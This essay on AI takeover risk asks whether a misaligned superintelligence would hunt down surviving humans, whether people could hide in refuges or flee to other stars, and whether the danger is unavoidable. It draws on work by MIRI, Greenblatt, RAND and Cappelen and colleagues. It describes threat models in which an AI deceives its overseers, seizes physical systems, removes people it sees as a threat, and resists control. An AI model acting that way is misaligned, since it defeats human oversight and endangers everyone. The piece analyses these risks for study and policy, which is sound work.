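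The agents in the Hugging Face incident surprised people without being much cleverer than them, so the incident doesn't show that intelligence makes agents unpredictable. Much of the surprise is explained by the number of agents, their unplanned contact with one another and a mistaken belief about the scoring. A smarter agent with the same goal might have tested that belief, handed in its answer and left Hugging Face alone. Greater intelligence can remove some of the mistakes that make an agent hard to predict, but it also gives the agent more ways to act. Even superhuman ability in one field doesn't remove every mistake, since people have found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

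In the results on Qwen3, the larger models became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent only on questions that were hard for them. This gives limited support to the hope that a superintelligence would be too incoherent to carry out a long plan against people, because a plan that looks long and difficult to a human might be easy for a superintelligence.

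## Whether a superintelligence would have reason to hunt people

A superintelligence that could carry out a long plan against people would still need a reason to do so. The popular image of machines hunting down the last humans comes largely from fiction, such as the Berserker stories that Fred Saberhagen began publishing in the 1960s. In those stories, ancient war machines roam the galaxy destroying all life because their builders designed them to. A novelist can give a machine any goal, but anyone who claims that a real superintelligence would hunt people has to explain how it would come to want them dead, or why some other goal would lead it to look for them.

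### Four ways of killing people

A misaligned superintelligence might kill people as a side effect of using the planet, to take resources, to remove a threat, or because killing people is itself one of its goals. How it would treat a thousand people hiding in the mountains would depend heavily on which of these motives it had.

Writers who expect extinction often stress side effects. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI that builds self-copying machinery so fast that waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Such an AI has no reason to search for people. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* points out that industrial growth, unlike a nuclear explosion,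 has no blast radius beyond which people are safe. If the oceans boil, people in the mountains die too, whether or not the AI knows they are there.

An AI seeking resources might take the air, water, farmland and sunlight that people live on. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that living things are themselves fuel. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning everything alive on Earth would yield about ten days' worth of sunlight, and could be done only once. A single human body holds roughly 150 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy, which a large solar farm produces in a few seconds. Finding one well-hidden person would probably use more energy than that, so an AI seeking resources would clear forests and cities but would have little reason to hunt down the last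 people in hiding.

The threat motive is different because it applies to people wherever they are. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. The second might be able to challenge the first even if people could not, and it could have different goals. Survivors might also sabotage the first machine's equipment. These threats give the first machine a reason to find people, even if it has no interest in anything they own.

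An AI that wants people dead has the most obvious reason to hunt them. Ryan Greenblatt considers this possibility in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which is about how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with preferences about humans in particular, and some could be hostile. Somebody else might pay it to threaten people. Greenblatt thinks all this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive now.

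### The threat from survivors

A superintelligence could have reason to hunt survivors even if it didn't hate them. MIRI compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because this helps it win. If survival and resources are useful for nearly any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence), then so is getting rid of anyone who might take them away. People have treated wolves this way. American states paid bounties for wolves because they killed livestock, and by the middle of the twentieth century hunters had wiped them out across most of the country.

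A search for people might also need little of a superintelligence's energy. Suppose the search used 1,000 gigawatts for a year, nearly a third of the world's present electricity consumption. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a millionth of a second, so the search would use a negligible share of the energy available to an AI that had captured most of the Sun's output. The share would be significant for an AI that had only just taken over.

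But killing people is only one way to stop them building a rival. Today's most capable AI systems need advanced chips, large data centres and a lot of electricity, and people hiding in the mountains have none of these. The AI could destroy the chip factories or guard them. Soares anticipates this reply and thinks that taking people apart would probably be easier than making every piece of infrastructure safe from whatever they build next. A footnote to the same essay reads, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

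Killing everyone is harder than this suggests. To be sure that nobody is left, the AI has to search every cave, island and submarine, so it ends up watching the whole planet anyway. Data centres are easier to detect than people because they give off a lot of heat and need a power supply. Survivors might find a way to build a superintelligence on much less hardware, so watching for data centres might not catch every attempt, but it would remove most of the threat with less effort than hunting people.

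People are also most dangerous to an AI early on, when they can still switch off or bomb its machines. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people than stronger ones, because they would have more trouble securing power without killing. But a weaker AI also depends on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. In *A TAI which kills all humans might...*, AI Impacts warns that a transformative AI (TAI) that kills everyone before it can run its own supply chain risks destroying itself. Greenblatt adds that sparing people might help it keep human allies for a while. Such an AI would have better reason to kill particular soldiers and engineers than to search the countryside for people, and once it no longer needed anybody, the people in the countryside would be much less of a danger to it.

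### Trade and sunlight

Perhaps people could stay useful for longer by trading with the AI. The usual argument rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, works through an example with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

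| Country | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both save time, although Freedonia is faster at everything.

Yudkowsky objects that the calculation assumes Sylvania will continue to exist. Freedonia might do better by seizing Sylvania's land. After the car arrived, owners sent many horses to slaughter because the horses' work was no longer worth their hay. Similarly, a superintelligence would gain by leaving people their share of sunlight only if they could produce more with it than the superintelligence could, which seems very unlikely. The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it gives the stronger party no reason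 to leave the weaker one its land.

A more popular hope is that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with the Earth. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would mean giving up that fraction of the energy. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire whom Yudkowsky credits with $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy fewer than three billion, and there are far more possible things than that.

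The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies will make this happen, because a company whose AI retired to the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. His reasoning plausibly describes what the companies intend, but it is a weaker argument about what a superintelligence would end up wanting.

The analogy shows that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so took few resources, but, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, it doesn't show that the AI would refuse. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive could do so with that much power, and that the size of the solar system would hardly matter.

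### Whether slight concern would be enough

Greenblatt uses a different method to reach a similar estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing people. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and that it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth. He and Yudkowsky therefore roughly agree on the amount but disagree about whether a misaligned AI would give it up.

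The forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) traces the disagreement to an exchange between Soares and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano thought it fairly plausible that an AI would be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is only about $100, and people spend far more than that protecting rare frogs or looking after old shrines. They also brought wolves back to Yellowstone in 1995. Soares accepts that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them, but he thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

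In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI's slight concern for people would interact with everything else it wanted, much as people who love nature might still like to remove the parasites. The AI might keep an edited version of humanity, or save space by turning everyone into software. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they say that in the most plausible survival story they know, an AI stores records of people and eventually sells a copy to aliens.

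Such concern could even give a superintelligence a reason to search for people. A machine that wanted to preserve, study or improve every human would have to find them all first, while an indifferent one might leave those in the mountains alone. The machine would not necessarily kill the people it found, although Greenblatt counts it as death if a machine turns someone into a very different person without their informed consent.

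Greenblatt puts the chance that misaligned AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%. He allows a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or because several AIs are racing one another and none can risk a delay. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and prevents mass death from industrial expansion. One reader who found his reasoning sensible still put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%, which leaves at most 8 to 12% after the same 20% allowance. Nobody has data that could settle which starting figure is closer to the truth, so these percentages mainly show how much two informed people's guesses differ.

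Even if Greenblatt is right about an AI's slight concern for people, that concern mainly protects them from an AI that would otherwise kill them by accident. He doesn't expect it to do much for people whom an AI sees as a threat or wants to kill.

### Adding up the costs

An AI deciding whether to search for survivors would compare the expected loss from leaving them alone with the resources a search would use plus any value it places on their lives. The expected loss is the chance that they build a successful rival multiplied by what the rival would take. The figures below are invented and are in trillionths of everything the AI expects to control. They assume that a rival would take half of that total and that a search always succeeds.

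| Situation | Chance of a rival | Expected loss | Cost of search | Value the AI places on survivors' lives | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI, no guard on chip factories | 1 in a million | 500,000 | 1 | 0 | Search |
| Slightly concerned AI, no guard | 1 in a million | 500,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Search |
| Indifferent AI, factories guarded | 1 in a trillion | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Leave alone |
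| Hostile AI, factories guarded | 1 in a trillion | 0.5 | 1 | −1,000 | Search |

People who believe the pursuit claim have the first row in mind, where a small chance of losing half of everything easily outweighs a search that takes few resources. The usual reply corresponds to the third row, where the survivors are so weak that even such a search isn't worthwhile. Even if guarding takes 0.1 units, the AI loses less by guarding than by searching. The slightly concerned AI would willingly give up about 450 units, Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight, but it would still hunt people if they had a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival, unless it guarded the factories.

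The table treats the survivors as a single group, which probably overstates the case for a complete search. The first million people might be easy to find and include some who could build a computer. The last hundred would be harder to find and much less able to build anything, so an AI that cares only about the threat may stop before it has killed everyone. An AI that values the deaths themselves would continue until finding the next survivor took more effort than the death was worth to it. RAND, an American research institute, has analysed whether an AI could kill everyone.

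The resources involved are all tiny compared with what a superintelligence might control, so a very slight preference about people, in either direction, could decide whether it hunts them. We can't infer that preference from knowing that the AI is intelligent and wants resources. MIRI rightly warns that not knowing an AI's goals is no reason to think good outcomes are as likely as bad ones, and compares most possible goals to losing lottery tickets. But a goal can be disastrous for humanity without giving the AI any reason to hunt people, since waste heat would be enough to kill them.

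Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of complete extinction at around 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of those percentage points, an active wish to kill for about four, and the struggle for power for another four or five. Hunting could therefore account for at most eight or nine points, and these include cases where the AI releases an engineered disease, which can spread without anyone searching for victims.

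## Whether people could hide or flee

To kill everyone, an AI would have to reach everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND studied whether an AI could do this. They left its motives aside and tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but a scenario that destroyed civilisation and left survivors didn't count.

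### Killing the last few people

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes a team's study of whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. The team found no plausible way for nuclear war to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and some would probably survive the fallout and the nuclear winter. The team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but didn't rule it out.

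Heating the climate looked more dangerous. Carbon dioxide alone would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the report also finds it unclear what an AI would contribute. Vermeer's summary, that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to wipe people out, is therefore a little more comforting than the report.

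Much of the difficulty of killing everyone lies in killing the last few survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, the disease would have to kill over 99.99995%. At a 99.99% death rate, if chance alone decided who lived, a town of 50,000 would have five survivors, who might not last long by themselves. But communities that cut themselves off before the disease reached them could survive whole. However deadly the disease was, the AI would still have to infect these communities or kill them in some other way.

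The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it, because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society collapsed.

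The first requirement holds only for the threats that the team studied. An AI could kill everybody with waste heat, for instance, without aiming to. The fourth requirement is a serious obstacle while AI depends on people for its electricity, but this may change. RAND warns in a separate paper that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own, in ways that resemble what people fear.

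### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that the RAND team had overlooked the usual way of taking over by force. Conquerors show enough strength to make a country surrender, and seldom kill everyone in it. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that had taken control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

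This answers the fourth requirement well. An AI in control could make people run the power stations while it built robots to do the work. It could also search indefinitely. A hidden community with a 1% chance of discovery each year has a 37% chance of staying hidden for a century, but less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for five centuries.

After the Dutch surrender, more than 20,000 Jews in the Netherlands hid from an occupier determined to find them, and over half of them survived. They relied on other people to shelter and feed them, and on Allied armies to end the occupation after five years. People hiding from an AI that controlled the whole world couldn't expect anyone to come and end its rule.

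The Observatory also objected that the RAND team had tried to predict what a mind much smarter than theirs would do. A superintelligence need not choose from three threats that people already worry about, and it may have options that people wouldn't recognise as dangerous. This weakens the reassuring part of RAND's findings, because a team has to consider every route to show that extinction is impossible, but needs only one workable route to show that it is possible. The objection is weaker against some of the four requirements, since an AI with no hold on the physical world can't kill anybody by any method. It also applies to the Observatory's own prediction that an AI would take control first, perhaps by manipulating the media or hiring people.

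### Whether anything could count against the claim

If a superintelligence may always have a method that nobody has thought of, no list of failed methods can refute the claim that it could kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint in their title. They also object that the people who predict disaster have no standard argument for anyone to answer. (They have an interest in the matter, since critics accuse them of doing AI work that will destroy the world.)

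The complaint is fair if the claim is only that some unknown method exists. That claim fits anything the RAND team could have found, so no finding could have counted for or against it. Most people who worry about extinction probably believe something that evidence could count against. If they would have worried more had RAND found an easy route, they should worry less because it found only hard ones. They should worry only slightly less, because three people studying three threats could easily have missed an easy route.

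The Observatory's fuller story is easier to check. An AI that takes control and later dispenses with people must be able to deceive its overseers, get hold of physical systems and run an economy of machines. Researchers can already test AI systems for deception, and can watch for the other two abilities. Failing to find these abilities in current systems is only weak evidence about much stronger systems, because some of the abilities may appear late. But anyone who argues this should be willing to say how capable a system would have to be before the signs ought to appear.

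Some claims about hiding and fleeing are testable without any theory of superintelligence, because they depend on heat, distance and the speed of light.

### Refuges and blind hazards

A refuge is a place built or chosen so that a small population can survive a global catastrophe. Several kinds of place already serve this purpose, though nobody planned them for it. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, mentions Swiss shelters with room for the whole population, nuclear submarines that can stay underwater for over 90 days, and more than 100 peoples with little outside contact. He thinks a catastrophe that refuges could help with would be very unlikely to kill all of these isolated peoples.

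Refuges work best against hazards that don't look for people. A virus reaches an island only if something carries it there, so an island can keep it out even if everyone knows where the island is. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Turchin and Green, 2018) points out that American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 flu because of its quarantine. SpaceWar's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (2022) reports on a paper that counts Western Australia, and even China, as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19.

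The remoteness that protects an island from a virus can also make it an obvious place for an enemy to search. Turchin and Green recall that Germany used remote islands as secret bases in the Second World War, and that the Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen, in the southern Indian Ocean, to see whether Germans were hiding there. Secrecy can fail on the mainland too. The bunker that the American government built for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia stayed secret only until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s.

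Beckstead classes runaway AI with alien invasion as an "overkill" catastrophe, one that would also kill people in refuges. He argues that such powerful hostile forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. His argument is only a sentence long and assumes that the AI is both very powerful and hostile. The RAND team, by contrast, doubted that an AI using known means could easily reach everyone. Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might decide it was not worth the effort to seek out small groups in remote places that posed no immediate risk to its interests, though this could change. They are more hopeful about a lesser danger, a large army of drones that attacks everybody because of a wrong command or a computer virus. They suggest that people on an island without robots could wait until the drones ran out of fuel and ammunition.

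*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets out what a good refuge needs, including isolation, self-sufficiency and secrecy. Its ideal is "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which a refuge could achieve underground, under water or in space. But the secrecy is meant to protect the inhabitants from other human survivors, and a superintelligence would be much harder to hide from. Some of the other requirements also make a refuge easier to find. For example, somebody outside has to know where it is so that people can reach it in an emergency.

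Heat may be the hardest thing to hide. Baum and colleagues note that an underground refuge must get rid of its waste heat or overheat, and they suggest piping the heat into groundwater or ice. If each of 1,000 inhabitants needs 10 kilowatts, mostly to grow food under lamps, the refuge gives off 10 megawatts for as long as they live there. Groundwater would spread this heat over a larger area, making it fainter but not removing it. Making food by chemical synthesis, which Baum and colleagues also discuss, would take less energy.

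Beckstead adds that a refuge is worth building only if its inhabitants can later help civilisation recover. If the AI is still in control, recovery could expose them, so they might have to remain few and poor to stay hidden. The AI might ignore a few hundred people fishing from an island, but it would more easily notice a growing population with factories and radios, and might see it as a threat.

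### A hundred refuges

Suppose people build 100 refuges and an AI has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, so that finding one refuge doesn't help the AI find another, the probability that it finds all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. On average, it would miss five.

But one method might find every refuge, such as a new way of detecting heat underground or a search through sales records for air filters. Beckstead mentions a single company that had built 1,100 private shelters by 2010, and anyone who read its customer files could presumably have located most of them. The table keeps the chance of finding any particular refuge at 95% and varies how much of that chance comes from a shared method.

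| Chance that one method finds every refuge | Chance of finding each refuge separately if that method fails | Chance that the AI finds all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 93.75% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 0% | 95% |

If an AI is at all likely to find a method that locates every refuge of the same kind, building another 100 of that kind hardly helps, and building different kinds helps more. If there were ten kinds, and the AI had an independent 95% chance of working out how to find every refuge of each kind, its chance of finding them all would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

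Hazards that can't adapt can also defeat many refuges at once. Most shelters hold no more than about a year's food, so a two-year winter would outlast the food in nearly all of them. But builders can store more food, and the winter won't get longer in response. A superintelligence could respond to any precautions it learned about, and an obvious strategy would be to look for one method that works on every refuge. The figure of 0.6% is far too optimistic for such an opponent.

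### Following people to Mars

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, visited Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. According to Gizmodo, which retells a report in the New York Times, Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk was supposedly speechless, and he later invested in DeepMind. *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, gives a milder version. In it, Musk's reasons for going to Mars were world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list.

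Hassabis's objection is a good one. A self-sufficient colony on Mars would protect its people from an asteroid hitting Earth, but it would be a poor refuge from a superintelligence, which would know where the colonists were and that they depended on machines for air. The superintelligence might not need to send a spacecraft, because it could attack the colony's computers by radio. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. The colonists might also take the AI with them, or build one of their own.

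### A chase between the stars

A ship on its way to another star would be harder to reach. Suppose that it travels at 0.1c, a tenth of the speed of light, and that a pursuer sets out 50 years later at 0.5c. The ship is by then 5 light years away. The pursuer gains 0.4 light years every year, so it catches the ship after 5/0.4 = 12.5 years, at a distance of 6.25 light years from Earth. In general, a pursuer with speed *u* catches a ship with speed *v* and a lead of *T* years after

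*vT*/(*u* − *v*) years.

If the ship travelled at 0.4c with the same lead, the chase would last 200 years and end 100 light years away. A pursuer that is no faster than the ship never catches it.

Even a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) is more than 1,700 times the speed of Voyager 1, a probe that has travelled beyond the Sun's planets. Bringing a 1,000-tonne ship to that speed takes about 4.5 × 10^20 joules, roughly three-quarters of the energy the world uses in a year, and slowing down at the other end takes more. People may well build a superintelligence before they can build such a ship. If the passengers settled at the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, they would arrive after 42 years at 0.1c. A pursuer that left Earth 8 years after they arrived would take a little over 8 years to reach them, so they would have about 16 years there.

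All this assumes that the pursuer knows where the ship is. The launch would be easy to see, but the ship could later change course and coast with its engine off. A pursuer whose estimate of the ship's direction was wrong by one degree would miss the ship by about a trillion kilometres after 6.25 light years.

The ship would still give off heat. If it gave off 10 megawatts, like the underground refuge, a telescope 5 light years away with a mirror of one square metre would catch about one photon (the smallest unit of light) every two years. A mirror 1,000 kilometres across would catch about 14,000 a second. An observer would still have to distinguish these photons from the glow of stars and dust, and they would show where the ship had been five years earlier. The ship could therefore hide from today's astronomers, but perhaps not from a superintelligence that could build enormous mirrors.

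A superintelligence might also block the ship's escape without looking for it. If it spread outwards at half the speed of light to collect resources, as in Bostrom's forecast of a growing sphere, it would soon overtake the ship. It might not notice the ship as it passed, but it could occupy all of the few dozen stars within 13 light years of the Sun. The passengers would then have to keep travelling or settle where the AI already was.

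The expansion of the universe limits pursuit only in the very long run, so it is little help to a ship with a 50-year lead. Nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach a galaxy now more than about 17 billion light years away, because the space in between grows too fast. But gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, so distances within that group don't grow with the universe. Even between clusters of galaxies, expansion separates two objects 5 light years apart by only about 10 centimetres a second, while the pursuer in the example gains 120,000 kilometres a second. For the chase to last five billion years, long enough for expansion to matter, the ship's speed would have to match the pursuer's to within one part in 100 million.

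## Whether the danger is unavoidable

Nobody will need to hide from a hostile superintelligence if people never build one, or if they keep control of any they build. People who call the danger unavoidable may mean that somebody will build a superintelligence whatever anyone else does, that nobody could control it once it existed, or both. Either claim could be true without the other. Even if both are true, the danger isn't certain, because an uncontrolled superintelligence might not harm people.

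### Whether somebody will build one regardless

Vinge thought competition made superintelligence inevitable, because if anyone passed up such an advantage, a rival would take it. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, explains that a successful developer would keep much of the reward, while everyone would share the risk. A developer who stops gives up the reward and hardly reduces the risk, because the others carry on.

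How strong this incentive is depends on how dangerous the competitors think the technology is. Suppose two countries can each race to build a superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each keeps what it has, worth 50 points. A country that races alone gets 100 and leaves its rival with 20, and if both race they get 40 each. But if either of them races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With these invented figures, a country can expect the following on average:

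| Choice | *p* = 10%, rival holds back | *p* = 10%, rival races | *p* = 60%, rival holds back | *p* = 60%, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 18 | 50 | 8 |
| Race | 90 | 36 | 40 | 16 |

If *p* is 10%, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, as Vinge's argument requires. If *p* is 60%, it does better by holding back if its rival does too, and it has reason to race only if it expects its rival to race. The main obstacle is then mistrust, which inspections might reduce. But both countries have to believe the danger is this great, and Cappelen and colleagues name the lack of such agreement as the first obstacle to a ban.

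A broader reason to expect superintelligence is Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. The conjecture includes no date, so it is compatible with a delay of several centuries. Bostrom has also recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which makes sense only if people can influence the order in which technologies arrive.

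Some people expect machines to replace humanity and don't regret it. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them, and that a war between them would kill billions. He sympathised with the Cosmists. But the machines are not inevitable in his forecast, because the Terrans might win.

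Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argues that a succession from humans to AI is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority or consensus governs humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. His first step is the weakest, because countries can agree to ban one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although those chemicals had affordable substitutes and superintelligence has none. Sutton also thinks people should prepare for the succession rather than fear it, but that is a view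 about whether it would be good, not evidence that it will happen.

### Whether anyone could control one

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody could safely control a superintelligence. He defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He focuses on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he considers the hardest case, because a solution to it would also work for the easier ones. He points out that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable, and that computer scientists normally check this before trying to solve a problem. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, which he thinks is not good enough when human survival is at stake.

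The lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible", one for a mathematical proof and the other for "I can't see any way to do that". The theorems about computation rule out only perfect guarantees that cover every program. Failure on the hardest version of the control problem also would not show that people must fail on easier versions, such as controlling a superintelligence that can't modify itself. Yampolskiy leaves those versions for later work.

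He also writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when the impacts are existential. This seems wrong, because a machine with a 1% chance of killing everyone is much safer than one with a 50% chance, even if nobody should switch on either. Anyone who won't accept a 1% risk has a good reason not to build the machine, and not building it would avoid the danger.

Controlling an AI is also different from being safe from it. Yampolskiy discusses a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeyed instantly in the fast lane of a motorway, it would be under the passenger's control but would probably get the passenger killed, and he agrees that exact obedience isn't desirable. Conversely, a superintelligence that ignored every order but liked people would be out of control without being a threat. People may therefore need much less than control in Yampolskiy's sense to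 survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion but reject the claim that somebody will build a superintelligence regardless. MIRI, their institute, writes that "If anyone builds ASI [artificial superintelligence], everyone dies". This judgement is about present methods. MIRI expects that a safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but thinks that working out how to build one could take several generations of researchers. Its leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide ban and an "off switch" for advanced AI, meaning that governments would track the relevant hardware, confine the work to a few monitored sites, and prepare to shut it down. These proposals make sense only if people can still choose not to build a superintelligence.

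### What would have to fail

Cappelen and colleagues list four things that could save humanity, each of which would be enough by itself:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

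Either plateau would refute the claim that somebody will build a superintelligence regardless. Alignment and oversight matter if somebody builds one. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so one can estimate the probability of this by multiplying the probabilities that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these probabilities is 90%, the probability that all four fail is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If each is 50%, it is about 6%.

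The paper illustrates the range with imaginary people who hold different opinions:

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
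| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues don't endorse any of these rows. They reject the strong optimist's row and commit only to a significant chance of destruction, "say at least 5%". Anyone who gives a lower figure has to be quite confident that something will prevent it. For instance, if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of working, alignment and oversight together must have more than a 75% chance of working to keep the chance of destruction below 5%.

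These figures cover a few thousand years, and "destroyed" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. The result depends on how one divides up the ways to survive. If the moderate optimist thought of a fifth way, with a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, the 6.25% would fall to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete.

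The danger would be unavoidable only if all four were certain to fail, and even the pessimist gives each a 10% chance. The same arithmetic shows why people who despair of control often campaign for a ban. Suppose someone sees a 5% chance of a technical plateau and a 95% chance that alignment and oversight would both fail. If a lasting ban has a 10% chance, the probability of destruction is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 81%. Raising the chance of a ban to 80% would cut it to 18%. For someone who sees only a 10% chance that alignment and oversight would both fail, the same change would cut the probability from about 9% to 2%.

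### Whether a lasting risk must eventually strike

Even if people controlled the first superintelligence, they would have to keep controlling it and every later one. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risks would add up. Most safety measures depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and over thousands of years even an unlikely failure has many chances to happen. Whenever researchers make a system safe, they are also tempted to build a more powerful one, which brings back the danger.

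The argument that disaster is unavoidable works if the risk stays constant. If there is a 1% chance of disaster every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. But the risk might fall as people learn more. If it starts at 1% a year and declines steadily by half every ten years, the chance of a disaster ever happening is about 14%.

| Risk each year | Total after 100 years | Total after 1,000 years | Total for ever |
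|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 1% in the first year, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 5% | 7% | 100% |

The total risk reaches 100% only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. In the last row it does, but so slowly that the total risk takes about 10^30 years to reach 50%. So even if a disaster is certain to happen eventually, it may be very unlikely in any period people care about.

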